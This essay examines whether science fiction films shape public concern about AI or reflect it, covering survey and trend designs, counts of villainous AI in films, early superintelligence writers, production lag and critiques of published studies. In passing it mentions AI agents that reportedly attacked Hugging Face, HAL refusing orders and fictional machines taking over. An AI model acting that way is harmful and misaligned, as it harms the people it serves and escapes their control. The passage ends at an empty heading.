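# Science fiction films and public concern about AI: which influences which

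## The question and why its direction is hard to establish

Science fiction films have shown machines turning against people for more than half a century. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), murders members of the crew. Skynet, the military AI of *The Terminator* (1984), starts a nuclear war. Many people worry about real artificial intelligence, and critics, journalists and AI researchers disagree about how the films are related to that worry.

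One common view is that the films taught people to fear AI. Startup Daily's *How The Terminator is shaping our concerns about AI, 40 years on*, an essay for the film's anniversary in October 2024, says the film "popularised society's fear" of machines that nobody can reason with. Reynolds (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, credits the series with almost 40 years of influence on how the public pictures AI gone astray. Some AI researchers have complained about this influence. When *Terminator: Dark Fate* opened in 2019, BBC News' *Why Terminator* reported fears in university and company laboratories that the film would mislead the public, and compared the series with *Jaws*, which gave many people ideas about sharks that the science did not support.

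That complaint combines a claim about cause (the films made people afraid) with a claim about truth (the fear is mistaken). The researchers based the claim about truth on the state of AI in 2019, when Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thought super-intelligent systems were "very far" off. The claim about cause is separate, because films could have spread a fear that later proved reasonable, or played no part in spreading a foolish one.

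The rival view is that films pick up fears that already exist. Its best-known source is the critic Susan Sontag. She thought the obsession with disaster in science fiction films mirrored unease about catastrophe in the nuclear age, as the University of Adelaide's *Love affair with disaster movies* (2023) explains. Sontag's own wording is less one-sided than the usual summary. SOAS's *Media MA student reflects on media spectacle and crisis* quotes her as saying that the films "reflect worldwide anxieties, and they serve to allay them". She therefore also thought that films affect viewers, though in the opposite way to the one critics of *The Terminator* allege. Senses of Cinema's *AI at the Movies and the Second Coming* applies her idea to films about AI and argues that they no longer reassure viewers, now that the android wins in films such as *Alien: Covenant* (2017).

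Popsicule's *From Jurassic Park to dreams of AI doom, pop culture shapes science* (2026) takes a middle position, describing a feedback loop in which science influences culture and culture in turn influences public debate and research. Most scholars would probably agree if pressed, but the loop is hard to measure. In *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) say that analysts generally presume such loops and that describing them in detail would be difficult.

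### What a film might change

The dispute often centres on superintelligence, meaning a machine far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Startup Daily's essay puts Skynet in that class. The A.V. Club's *What's behind Hollywood's—and Trump's—obsession with making AI "super"* (2026) treats the word as a rebranding that distracts from the human problems with AI. *The Terminator*, the most famous film on the subject, spends little time on superintelligence. It mostly follows a cyborg assassin through Los Angeles, and Adom Online's *How 1984's The Terminator predicted our AI fears* finds that it has "very little to say about AI itself". Researchers have mostly asked people about AI or robots in general, so a person who tells a pollster that AI is worrying may be thinking of a lost job or a surveillance camera rather than Skynet.

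Which response a researcher measures also matters. Attention is how much people search for, read about or talk about a subject, whatever they think of it. Concern is how likely or how serious people judge the harm from AI to be. The most extreme harm is human extinction, and the possibility that AI causes it is called AI extinction risk (some authors say "existential risk", which also covers permanent collapse). Support for AI is approval of developing or funding it. A hit film could lead millions of people to search for AI without changing how dangerous they think it is. Somebody may also think AI is dangerous and still want the government to fund it, perhaps from fear that another country will develop it first.

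In surveys, the images people associate with AI don't always match their opinions of it. Nader and colleagues questioned 1,222 US residents in spring 2020. When asked about images of AI in entertainment, 527 people picked killer robots, but only 228 thought that AI could take over the world, and 48.8% were optimistic about its future while 19.8% were pessimistic. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, asked Americans for the first thing that came to mind about AI, and found no significant relation between naming a science fiction portrayal and supporting or opposing the technology. *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice* reports a remark from a focus group on AI in medicine that suggests one reason. The speaker had probably first picked up the idea of AI from Arnold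 Schwarzenegger's films, and had concluded from them that it was "a fantasy world".

### Four explanations for the same link

Suppose that concern about AI is high in years with many films about killer machines, or that people who watch such films worry more than people who don't. At least four explanations would fit.

The films may change their viewers. Valkenburg, Peter and Walther (2016), in *Media effects*, define media effects as changes in a person's beliefs, emotions, attitudes or behaviour that result from media use. By that definition, a difference between two groups of people doesn't count as an effect unless a film caused someone to change.

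Influence may also run the other way, with AI events or existing concern changing what studios make and what audiences watch. For example, in September 2026, after a week of warnings from insiders at AI companies, the journalists on NPR's *Cineplexity* (2026) returned to *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* and *Ex Machina*. The science correspondent Geoff Brumfiel had just rewatched the ending of *Ex Machina*, and compared its unreadable robot with the AI agents that had recently attacked the company Hugging Face. Golding, in *La apuesta de Trump por la IA inquieta a estadounidenses*, describes a similar sequence in politics. Donald Trump dismissed worries about AI's risks as a "farsa" (a sham), and an indignant user of X replied that *Terminator* had become a documentary series. In both cases the news came first and people used films to describe it, but the films may already have made these people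 readier to be alarmed.

A common cause is a third factor that increases both film-making and public concern. An advance in AI, for example, might lead a studio to back a script and separately make the public worry. A feature film usually takes years to make, while a news story can take an hour, so public concern may rise well before the film comes out even if it did not cause the film to be made.

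Finally, people already interested in technology choose to watch science fiction, so viewers differ from others before they see a film. Like a breakthrough in AI, the interest behind this self-selection is strictly a common cause, but it varies between people rather than from year to year.

The type of data determines which of these explanations a researcher can tell apart. Trend data are counts or poll results for a whole population over time. A one-off survey questions each person once. A panel survey questions the same people more than once, so researchers can measure how each person changes. In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly assign people to see the film or something else. The table shows what each explanation predicts if no other explanation applies.

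| Explanation | Trend data | One-off survey | Panel survey | Randomised experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films change viewers | Concern shifts after a release, most where most people saw the film | Viewers and non-viewers differ | Viewers' answers shift after they watch | The film group answers differently |
| Events or concern change what people make and watch | News or concern rises first, viewing and production later | Viewers and non-viewers differ | Earlier concern predicts later viewing | No difference |
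| Common cause | Films and concern both rise after an advance in AI, in either order | Little difference, unless the advance reached viewers and non-viewers unequally | Viewers and non-viewers shift alike | No difference |
| Self-selection | No shift | Viewers and non-viewers differ | The gap exists at the first interview and does not grow | No difference |

### What each design can show

The one-off survey is the cheapest design that looks at individuals, and the easiest to read too much into. For example, in an invented population of 1,000 people, 200 are technology enthusiasts, of whom 80% watch science fiction and 70% support AI. Of the other 800, 25% watch science fiction and 50% support AI. Films have no effect on anyone, and within each group viewers and non-viewers support AI at the same rate.

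| Group | Viewers | Viewers who support AI | Non-viewers | Non-viewers who support AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts (200) | 160 | 112 (70%) | 40 | 28 (70%) |
| Others (800) | 200 | 100 (50%) | 600 | 300 (50%) |
| Everyone (1,000) | 360 | 212 (58.9%) | 640 | 328 (51.3%) |

In this population, 58.9% of viewers support AI, compared with 51.3% of non-viewers. The whole gap exists because enthusiasts make up 44% of viewers and only 6% of non-viewers, but a pollster who asked only about viewing and support might conclude that science fiction increases support. Self-selection can also hide a real effect. If films lowered support by five percentage points among everyone who watched, 53.9% of viewers would still support AI, more than among non-viewers, and the films would look harmless or even helpful to AI's standing.

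The usual remedy is to compare enthusiasts with enthusiasts and others with others, which makes the gap vanish in the invented case. This works only for traits that the researchers thought to measure and measured well, and enthusiasm for technology is hard to measure. Journalists often overlook this difficulty. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* states that entertainment "strongly shapes" how people see AI and cites a University of Texas study, apparently the survey by Nader and colleagues. That was a one-off survey, and it found that people who got their information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe that AI could take over the world.

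Panel surveys are stronger because each person serves as their own baseline. If researchers know how a viewer felt about AI in March, they can test whether viewing predicts a change by September. Brewer and colleagues used their two rounds of interviews in 2020 this way. The same design can test the reverse path. In research on partisan news, *News media impact on sociopolitical attitudes* examines both whether news use predicts later attitudes and whether attitudes predict later news use. Testing both directions for films would separate their effect on viewers from the effect of concern on viewing. Events between interviews can still confuse the results. If science fiction enthusiasts read more than others about an AI breakthrough in June and change their minds because of it, the September interviews may link viewing to a change in attitudes that the films didn't cause.

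Random assignment deals with that problem. If 500 of the 1,000 invented people are randomly assigned to watch a film, each group will include about 100 enthusiasts, and traits that nobody measured will be roughly balanced too. A later difference between the groups is then good evidence that the film caused it. But experimenters make people watch films that many of them would never have chosen, usually question them soon afterwards, and learn nothing about why studios make such films.

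Some experimenters therefore let one group choose what to watch. *News Framing and Preference-Based Reinforcement* included such a group in an experiment on television commentary about COVID-19. Participants' earlier view of the pandemic's severity strongly predicted their later view (a standardised coefficient of .83, where 1 would be a perfect match if there were no other predictors), and their choice of broadcaster added a smaller amount (.15). The paper interprets this as reinforcement, meaning that people picked what suited them and came away more convinced. Slater's (2014) *Reinforcing Spirals Model* presents a general theory of this pattern, in which selective exposure and media effects are parts of one process. If the theory holds for science fiction, self-selection and film effects are both real, and asking which one explains the link is partly the wrong question.

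Trend data are better suited to studying public attention to AI than concern about it. Searches and news articles are counted continuously, and the counts can be compared with a film's exact release date. Polls on concern are less frequent, and a film may open in the same month as a new AI product. A national average also doesn't show whether the people who became worried were the ones who saw the film.

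### How a film could influence belief

A frame is a storyline that tells an audience what an issue is about. Two recur in research on AI: social progress, in which a technology solves problems and improves lives, and Pandora's box, in which it escapes control and leads to disaster. Brewer and colleagues treat Frankenstein's monster as the archetype of Pandora's box and Skynet as a classic case. They also warn against equating frames in general with positions for or against. For instance, a storyline about who controls AI could justify public funding for national security or a ban on state use of facial recognition. On this account, a film matters because it gives people a plot into which they can fit later news.

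Priming means bringing something to mind just before asking a question, to see whether the answer changes. The theory is that people answer from whatever comes to mind most easily, and that things they have seen recently or often come to mind more easily. A picture of the Terminator above a survey question might therefore raise the concern people report without changing what they would say a week later. Good Authority describes one test of killer-robot images in which the pictures had an effect only among people who had already seen or read a lot of science fiction.

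Cultivation theory concerns a much slower process. The communication scholar George Gerbner and colleagues developed it in the 1970s for television, arguing that long exposure to a medium's dominant portrayals shapes what viewers believe about the world. Later researchers applied it to single genres, including science fiction. An experiment with one clip can support a claim about priming, but it provides little evidence for or against cultivation, because researchers can't randomly assign people to twenty years of films.

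Cultivation also depends on what the genre shows, and science fiction includes both Data, the helpful android in *Star Trek*, and Skynet. Surveys that measure only how often people watch "science fiction" combine the two. If friendly machines raise support for AI and murderous ones lower it, the genre's average effect could be near zero even if individual films had real effects.

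## What films about intelligent machines show, and how AI research and news shape them

Since 2024, several people have counted how many intelligent machines in films are friendly and how many are murderous. Their results differ a good deal, mostly because they chose different films and asked different questions about them.

### How often the machine is the villain

The largest count is in Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, a 2025 newsletter article. It used a model trained to find AI characters in more than 24,000 Wikipedia film summaries and classify them as humanity's friend or foe. AI appears in almost 15% of this decade's mainstream films, after a large rise in the 1980s and another that began in the 2010s. It is a villain about half the time, a proportion that has stayed roughly constant for seventy years. About one mainstream film in fourteen now has an AI villain,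 a larger share than two generations ago only because more films include AI.

Andrew Maynard, who writes about technology and society, instead classified films by the sort of future they show. His *AI movies may be less dystopian than we think*, published in Future of Being Human in May 2026, covers 169 films from 31 countries with AI at the centre of the plot, dating from 1927 to 2026. He classed 32% as dystopian, meaning that people suffer in a world much worse than the present, partly because of AI. Another 22% show "continuation", the present with AI added, and 12% show "protopia", a future that keeps improving without becoming perfect. The dystopian share has fallen over the century. Among the five countries and regions that Maynard compared, films from the United States are the least dystopian, while those from Britain and Japan are darker.

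Maynard calls the categories subjective and the work short of publication quality. He used an AI system, Claude Code, as a research assistant and found it "not-always-reliable". His definitions probably matter more. The films most relevant to AI extinction risk, in which AI defeats, displaces or exterminates humanity, are classed separately as "supersession" and don't count towards the 32% classed as dystopia. Maynard divided the 34% of films outside dystopia, continuation and protopia among supersession and four other categories, so the share with a bad future could be anywhere from 32% to 66%.

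He also gave every film the same weight, although he thinks a Hollywood blockbuster probably influences society far more than a small independent film. For example, if three out of ten films are dystopian and sell 20 million tickets each, while the other seven sell one million each, dystopias make up 30% of the films but about 90% of the tickets sold.

Weighting films by audience wouldn't necessarily make the overall portrayal of intelligent machines more negative, however. *The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (Peiro, Loup and Aroles, 2025) sorts 113 films about robots and AI from the film database IMDb into groups. *Star Wars* dominates the group in which machines mostly support people, and that group had large budgets and high takings.

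The percentages in that paper are shares of text, not of films. Peiro and his co-authors fed 565 pages of synopses to a program that groups passages by the words they have in common. It sorted 73% of the text into six groups. The researchers named the largest "antagonist" (27% of the classified text) and the next "support" (22%). The antagonist group is marked by words that suggest a chase, such as "grab", "door", "truck" and "pistol", and *The Terminator* belongs there at least partly because its synopsis contains so much shooting. Although HAL murders people in *2001*, that film's synopsis evidently has more to do with politics than pursuit, and it landed in the smallest group, "institution" (8%), with *WarGames* and *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), in which a government hands its defences to a supercomputer.

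Boyd's hobby project, *What 100 Years of Movies Say About the Probability of AI Doom*, comes closest to measuring how often films show extinction. It sorts films by whether AI ends up killing or enslaving humanity. Of the 157 films in its table, 20 end with the machines winning for good, 81 have someone avert the threat, and 56 contain no such threat. The figures are rough, since Boyd elsewhere gives the size of the dataset as 61 films and puts complete doom at one film in nine, while his table gives one in eight. Still, the pattern is believable, because a popular film usually needs a hero who wins. About two-thirds of the films contain a threat to humanity, and in four out of five of those someone stops it, which would fit Sontag's idea that disaster films allay anxieties as well as reflect them.

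Two academic analyses used narrower selections. SocietyByte's *Threat, liberation and relationship* (2024) summarises a study of feature films from the 1970s to the 2010s, made in Europe, North America and Australia. AI endangers society as a whole in 15 of them and individuals in 14, while other films show AI as a liberator or as a partner in a relationship. Valdivia Alonso's *Imagining AI futures in mainstream cinema* (2026) examines nine films with at least 200,000 votes on IMDb and links the famous live-action dystopias to pessimism about technology. Requiring that many votes selects the films people remember, which is reasonable for studying influence but poor for describing the genre.

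| Source | Films | What the count records | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stat Significant | Over 24,000 Wikipedia summaries of films of all kinds | Whether an AI character is friend or foe | Foe about half the time |
| Future of Being Human | 169 films from 31 countries | The kind of future shown | 32% dystopian, with human defeat in a separate category |
| Boyd | 157 films | Whether AI kills or enslaves humanity | Yes in 20, averted in 81, no such threat in 56 |
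| Peiro and colleagues | Synopses of 113 films | Which words occur together | "Antagonist" 27% of classified text, "support" 22% |
| SocietyByte | Western features, 1970s to 2010s | The type of story | AI threatens society in 15 films, individuals in 14 |
| Valdivia Alonso | Nine films with 200,000 or more votes | How the film imagines AI's future | Live-action dystopias go with pessimism |

Maynard found a falling share of dystopias and Stat Significant found a constant share of villains. Both could be right, though the trends seem to conflict, because a film can have a murderous robot and still end in a pleasant future. Very few films about AI date from before 1950, so a handful of early dystopias such as *Metropolis* (1927) can also make the starting share of dystopias look high.

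None of these counts separates superintelligent machines from other AI. Stat Significant used a model to find any robot or sentient assistant, and most of the machines it found are probably no cleverer than the people around them. In nine films, Valdivia Alonso found that rebellious AI tends to be an independent general intelligence, able to do many kinds of task, and that the films featuring it are very violent. If this holds for more than nine films, audiences seldom see a very capable machine turn against people without much violence.

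### What screenwriters took from researchers

Mathematicians worried about machines cleverer than people well before HAL. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Wilks (2019) traces the idea of superintelligence back at least to 1951, when Alan Turing warned that machines might think more intelligently than we do. Even if people could still switch such machines off, Turing said, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled".

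The statistician I. J. Good, Turing's wartime colleague, gave an argument for this worry. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which later writers usually date to 1965, defines such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

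Good's opening sentence says that human survival depends on building the machine early, so warning people was not his main aim. But he noticed that people seldom raised the question of control outside science fiction, so a founding text on superintelligence gives novelists some credit for raising it first. flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* records that he gave talks on the subject in October 1962 and January 1963, and finished a first draft that April. The ideas were therefore circulating before Stanley Kubrick and the novelist Arthur C. Clarke began to write *2001*.

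On 22 September 1965, Stanley Kubrick wrote a memo to Roger Caras, vice-president of his production company, saying he badly needed "a mad computer expert" to help with dialogue and jargon and asking whether IBM could lend him one. BFI's *Stanley Kubrick seeks ‘mad computer expert’* reproduces the memo. In another memo, dated 31 August 1966, Kubrick asked whether IBM knew that one of the story's main themes was "a psychotic computer", because he didn't want the company to feel swindled.

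Marvin Minsky, who helped to found AI as a field, also advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*. In a 2011 Web of Stories interview, *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, Minsky recalled that Kubrick first came to ask about computer graphics, but eventually had artists draw the flickering screens by hand. Kubrick also invited Minsky to the studio, but told him almost nothing about the story. He was curious about AI too, and asked whether computers would speak coherently by 2001. Minsky expected their voices to be very good by then, but doubted that they would understand much of what they said. In the film, HAL speaks beautifully, as Minsky expected, but also understands everything it hears.

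Good's own part is harder to establish. Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009) dates his trip to Hollywood to 1967, while an archivists' blog at Virginia Tech puts the consulting before his move to the United States that year and says HAL "presumably owed much" to him. If Good went in 1967, Kubrick had already had his psychotic computer for at least several months. There is firmer evidence from Clarke, who in 1968 used the names of Good and Minsky to explain how HAL became able to think, as IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* points out.

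Researchers therefore helped to make HAL believable, but the memos and Minsky's account give little reason to think that they also suggested the murders. Although this is the film most often associated with Good, it leaves out his central idea, the intelligence explosion. Unlike Good's machine, HAL never designs a successor, and one astronaut with access to its circuits can shut it down.

Vernor Vinge's work as a researcher is hard to separate from his work as a storyteller. He published his first story in June 1965 and was a professor of mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*. He also taught computer science, and in 1983 he borrowed the word "singularity" from physics for an article about the future of intelligence, according to Popular Science's *Vernor Vinge, influential sci-fi author who warned of AI ‘Singularity,’ has died*.

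Ten years later, in *Technological Singularity*, written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and named human extinction as one possible result. He quoted Good's definition and complained that Good had not followed it to its most disturbing consequences. He thought science fiction writers had perhaps felt the impact first, because their job was to write specific stories about what technology might do, and they kept finding that they couldn't see past the arrival of superhuman minds. His references include stories by Isaac Asimov, Frank Herbert and himself alongside technical papers. Vinge wrote prose fiction rather than films, though, so his career is better evidence about science fiction in general than about films.

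Two films released during the public warnings about AI in 2014 and 2015 have different ties to research. In *Transcendence* (2014), a scientist whose mind is later uploaded to a computer tells an audience that some researchers speak of the Singularity. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had popularized that word, and the plot resembles his predictions about uploading minds. The resemblance is weak evidence that the film drew on his work, particularly since Vinge had used the word before him. *Ex Machina* has a more direct connection. Its writer and director, Alex Garland, had read a book about consciousness by the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who later advised him on the film. Research shaped the film's treatment of whether its robot is conscious more than its treatment of whether the robot is dangerous.

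### A plot older than the computer

The story of machines turning on their makers is older than electronic computers, so it can't have originated in AI research. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a country has destroyed its advanced machines for fear that they would evolve beyond human control. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) ends with artificial workers wiping out nearly all of humanity. Peiro and colleagues credit Čapek with the first use of the word "robot". Researchers didn't adopt the name "artificial intelligence" until the 1950s.

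Events outside AI may well have shaped both of these older works. Butler was drawing on Darwin's theory of evolution, then quite new, and Čapek was writing in an age of mass production, soon after the Russian Revolution. The same could be true of many later films. A screenwriter in 1984 could write *The Terminator* using the fear of nuclear war and a very old plot about rebellious servants, with almost no knowledge of computer science.

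AI research may have made the dangerous machines in films more intelligent. Michigan Public's *'Open the pod bay door, HAL'* (2023) contrasts HAL with earlier malevolent robots, which relied more on strength than intelligence, and describes how audiences in 1968 were shocked when a computer calmly refused an order. In the films that SocietyByte describes, the machines of the 1970s to the 1990s were still threatening more for their toughness and physical strength. This weakens the view that films from this period taught the public to fear superintelligence.

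Studios also copy what sells. Stat Significant attributes the rise in AI characters in the 1980s to the success of *Star Wars*, which convinced Hollywood that science fiction could make money. It attributes the later rise to demand for franchise films full of computer-generated spectacle, where superpowered robots fit in easily. If this is right, the number of machines on screen could double without any news from AI research or any change in what the public feared. The explanation is one writer's reading of a graph, but it is a reason not to treat the number of AI films in a decade as a measure of public anxiety.

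### Production lag

A film takes so long to make that it can't respond to news from the month it opens. Kubrick and Clarke worked on *2001* for four years, according to APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2026). It premiered in Washington on 2 April 1968. The special effects alone took so long that the lead actor, Keir Dullea, made another film and starred in a play between finishing his scenes and the release, according to Smithsonian magazine's *“2001” Celebrates 50 Years* (2018). After NASA launched a probe towards Mars, Kubrick looked into insuring the film against the discovery of alien life before he finished it, because he thought nobody would then pay to see it, but he turned down the premium he was offered.

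The lag has not shrunk much. Luca Guadagnino's *Artificial* dramatises the week in 2023 when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and then took him back. Amazon planned to release it in early 2027, more than three years after the events. Faber (2026) reports in *What Does AI Creep Mean for Hollywood?* that Amazon dropped the film in June 2026, when it was almost complete and $40 million had been spent, and explained only that another studio would serve it better. So even when a film is clearly about AI news, its release date depends on decisions that have little to do with the news cycle.

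*M3GAN*, a horror film about an AI doll that becomes self-aware and kills people, was already in production before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It opened on 6 January 2023, 37 days after the release, which is too short a time to write, shoot, edit and distribute a feature film. The film-makers may have been thinking of earlier technology, such as voice assistants. This case is the most likely to mislead because the dates make the film look like a response to ChatGPT.

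Critics make a similar mistake when they compare a character to the latest product. Stat Significant calls the Entity, the villain of *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), a "malfunctioning ChatGPT". The Entity had already appeared in the previous film, which began shooting in 2020, before ChatGPT was released, and opened in July 2023.

Production lag rules out only ChatGPT's influence on the making of *M3GAN*. News can still affect how a finished film reaches the public, because a studio can recut a trailer, move a release date or reshoot a scene in months. Parrot Analytics' *Audiences are turning to classic films to understand the current AI craze* (2023) describes *M3GAN* as perfectly timed for a wave of anxiety that was just building. That is a claim about why people bought tickets, and it could be true even if the script was written years earlier. The lag also does not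 settle whether *M3GAN* made anybody more worried in January 2023.

A test of whether AI news shapes films should compare each year's films with the news from about two to four years earlier. If that lag is right, ChatGPT should have had little effect on the number of AI films before 2025. IMDb's listings are consistent with this, though they are weak evidence. In 2025 the site showed 20 feature films tagged "artificial intelligence" for 2022, 21 for 2023 and 11 for 2024. The drop in 2024 doesn't necessarily mean that studios had lost interest, because Hollywood's writers and actors were on strike for much of 2023, which delayed many productions.

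### Demand for old films after ChatGPT

Old films avoid the problem of lag. If people suddenly want to see *2001* in 2023, the cause must be something that happened after Kubrick made it.

Parrot Analytics, which sells audience data to the entertainment industry, found that demand rose for nearly all the films about AI it looked at in the four months after ChatGPT's release. Demand rose most for *2001*, by 64.4%, and *2001* was also the oldest of the films with the largest gains. Demand for *Terminator: Dark Fate* rose by more than 50%, and the rest of that series gained too. Over the same months, worldwide Google searches for "ChatGPT" reached a first peak in mid-December, climbed steeply from the start of January and were highest on 21 March.

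"Demand" here means attention to films, including attention from people who haven't watched them. TheWrap's *AI-Themed Movies Are on the Rise*, written by one of the company's analysts, explains that the index combines consumer research, streaming, downloads, social media and other signs of engagement. A social media post about HAL therefore adds to the demand for *2001* even if the person posting didn't watch the film. The index is a commercial product, and outsiders can't check its exact formula. It doesn't measure concern about AI or single out superintelligence.

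The timing nevertheless suggests that news came first and interest in the films followed. Most of these films had been available for years, and *2001* for more than half a century, whereas AI had just become a subject of daily conversation. Interest also rose in nearly all of them at once, which would be an odd coincidence if each rise had a separate cause. Among the explanations for a link between films and concern, this pattern fits the one in which events influence audiences.

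It is unclear how much of the 64.4% increase in demand was due to ChatGPT. On 1 December 2022, one day after ChatGPT's release, the magazine *Sight and Sound* announced that film directors had voted *2001* the greatest film of all time. That must have led some people to watch it again, but it is unlikely to have raised demand for *Terminator: Dark Fate*. *M3GAN*, a hit in January, may have raised demand for older films about killer machines by reminding its audience of them. A comparison with old science fiction films without AI would help to separate these influences. If demand for those had risen by 40% over the same winter, perhaps because people watch more films at Christmas, most of ChatGPT's apparent effect would disappear.

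Parrot Analytics goes further and says that audiences were turning to these films to understand what AI might mean for humanity. Its figures can't show that, because people may have wanted an explanation, a scare, or just to see the film everyone was quoting. The evidence for the alarms of September 2026 is even weaker, and consists largely of journalists, such as those at NPR, describing how much more real the old films now felt to them.

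Even a crude demand index can influence what studios make next, because studios buy it. In April 2023 Parrot told its readers that AI would stay in the news for a long time and that any new film or series about it would probably benefit. A studio that acted on this prediction that month and worked at the pace planned for *Artificial* would have had its film in cinemas in mid-2026.

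## Film releases compared with public attention and concern over time

If films make the public more worried about AI, concern should rise more after a big release than it would have without the film. Comparing a graph of film releases with a graph of concern can't show this, because concern may already be rising and AI news may arrive in the same weeks as the film, as news about ChatGPT did when *M3GAN* came out.

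### How to test a trend

The usual method is to forecast concern from its own past and from AI news, then add film releases and see whether the forecast improves. In its simplest form the regression is:

Concernₜ = a + b·Concernₜ₋₁ + c·Newsₜ₋₁ + d·Filmsₜ₋₁ + errorₜ

Here t is a month and t−1 is the month before. Concern is the percentage of people who tell pollsters they are worried about AI, News is the number of articles about AI, and Films is the number of AI films released, preferably weighted by the size of each release. The constant a is a baseline, while b, c and d measure how much each earlier quantity adds to the forecast. The error is the difference between actual and forecast concern. If past releases add nothing to the forecast, d will be close to zero. Statisticians call this a Granger test, after the economist Clive Granger, and often include several earlier months instead of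 one.

A d well above zero would show that films help to predict concern, but not that they cause it. The equation may leave out something that affects both, such as a product launch that few newspapers covered. Films take so long to make that a release is seldom a response to last month's news, which reduces this problem a little, but ticket sales may well respond to that news.

The test can also miss a real effect. Suppose 5% of adults see a film and it raises concern among them by ten percentage points, a large effect. The national figure would rise by only half a point, which is well within the margin of error of about three points for a poll of 1,000 people.

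The greatest obstacle is the shortage of polls. Our World in Data describes long-run, comparable opinion data on AI as rare and lists two YouGov surveys among the few exceptions. Each is repeated twice a year, which produces only ten data points in five years. In one, American workers say whether they worry about their jobs being automated. In the other, respondents say whether they think robots will ever surpass human intelligence, which is close to the subject of superintelligence but measures what people expect rather than what they fear.

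### The "Pygmalion effect" study

Mateo Sanguino (2025) published a test of this kind in *The Pygmalion effect in AI*. The term comes from a 1968 study of schools, in which teachers' expectations seemed to influence how well their pupils did. He proposes that films create expectations about AI which then influence research and regulation. The abstract goes further and refers to "the significant influence of films on public perception".

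His simplest evidence compares the number of AI films on IMDb each year since 1950 with the number of scientific papers on AI. The two are closely correlated, with an R² of 0.843, meaning that a straight line relating them accounts for 84% of the variation. But both numbers grew over that period, and any two quantities that grow together will produce a high R². The number of air passengers would probably correlate with the number of AI papers just as well. R² is also the same whichever quantity is treated as the cause, so it can't show which influenced the other. The relationship does not hold in the most recent years, when AI films fell from 28 in 2019 to 15 in 2024 while papers more than doubled, from 22,277 to 51,246.

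Mateo Sanguino then ran Granger tests on papers, films and laws, using one number a year for each from 2017 to 2024. He reports that papers predict films two years later, and that films predict laws after both one year and two. Eight years are far too few. A test that looks back two years can use only six of them to estimate five coefficients, so almost any numbers would fit well. He also used a chi-square test, which suits large samples. The F test, which allows for small ones, gives p-values between 0.28 and 0.51 for his two-year results, and raises the p-value of the one-year result for films and laws from 0.006 to about 0.10. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no relationship, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

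The paper also reverses the direction of some tests. Recalculating them from its yearly counts reproduces the published figures for films and laws exactly, but only when testing whether past laws predict films. Testing the paper's claim that films predict laws gives p-values of 0.77 and 0.84. The published figures for papers and films are also reversed, and match the test of whether films predict papers. The cause may be a mistake in using software that sets the direction of the test by the order of two columns.

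None of these tests includes public concern. The only opinion data come from a one-time online poll that a Spanish news outlet opened to anyone, in which 75% of 4,883 respondents called the European Union's AI law necessary. The study therefore provides no evidence that films changed what the public thinks about AI or superintelligence. Mateo Sanguino concedes that Granger tests don't establish true causation, but his results are much weaker than that general caution suggests.

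### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

Newspapers provide a much longer record than polls. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Fast and Horvitz searched more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 for paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and found over 8,000. Three paid online workers rated how relevant each paragraph was to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was, and marked any specific hopes and fears it expressed.

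Coverage of AI fell after 1987, when investment in the field collapsed, and was lowest in 1995. It began to rise steeply in late 2009. Throughout the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by about two or three to one, and both kinds multiplied after 2009. The share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control of AI was more than three times as high in the last few years of the period as in the 1980s.

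That tripling is based on only 231 mentions over thirty years. Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph as a mention if even one worker ticked it. When they checked this rule on concern about military uses of AI, 81% of the ticked paragraphs did express that concern. If the rule was equally accurate for loss of control, about 44 of the 231 mentions are mistakes. Films may also have affected the count directly, because the researchers defined loss of control using Skynet and *Ex Machina* as examples. A review of a *Terminator* film could therefore be counted as fear of AI, and the share of AI articles about fiction was also growing.

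The release dates of the major films fit the rise in coverage poorly. *Terminator 2*, the most successful film of 1991, came out while coverage was falling toward its 1995 low. *The Matrix* (1999), *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001) and *I, Robot* (2004) opened years before the steep rise began. *Terminator Salvation* does fit, having opened in May 2009, but it earned less than either of the two *Terminator* films before it, and the least popular of the three seems unlikely to have had the largest effect.

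Fast and Horvitz say the cause of the rise is unclear. They note that it followed a revival of neural networks, the technique behind most AI today, and a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar in California where AI researchers discussed the long-term effects of their work. Horvitz co-chaired the panel behind that meeting, so he may be inclined to remember it as important. But the explanation also fits the newspaper's subject keywords. "Science fiction" was most strongly associated with AI in the early 1990s, when there was little coverage, and "doomsday" appears among the typical keywords only after 2010.

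This comparison is good evidence against a quick effect of films on how much newspapers write about AI, but it could miss a slow one. A child who saw *Terminator 2* in 1991 could have been a reporter by 2014, and comparing release dates with the following year's articles would not detect that influence. Articles in the *Times* are also not a direct measure of public concern. To measure it more directly, Fast and Horvitz trained a program to find loss-of-control fears in Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015. The trend there was similar, though Reddit's users weren't typical of the public either.

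### 2014 and 2015 by date

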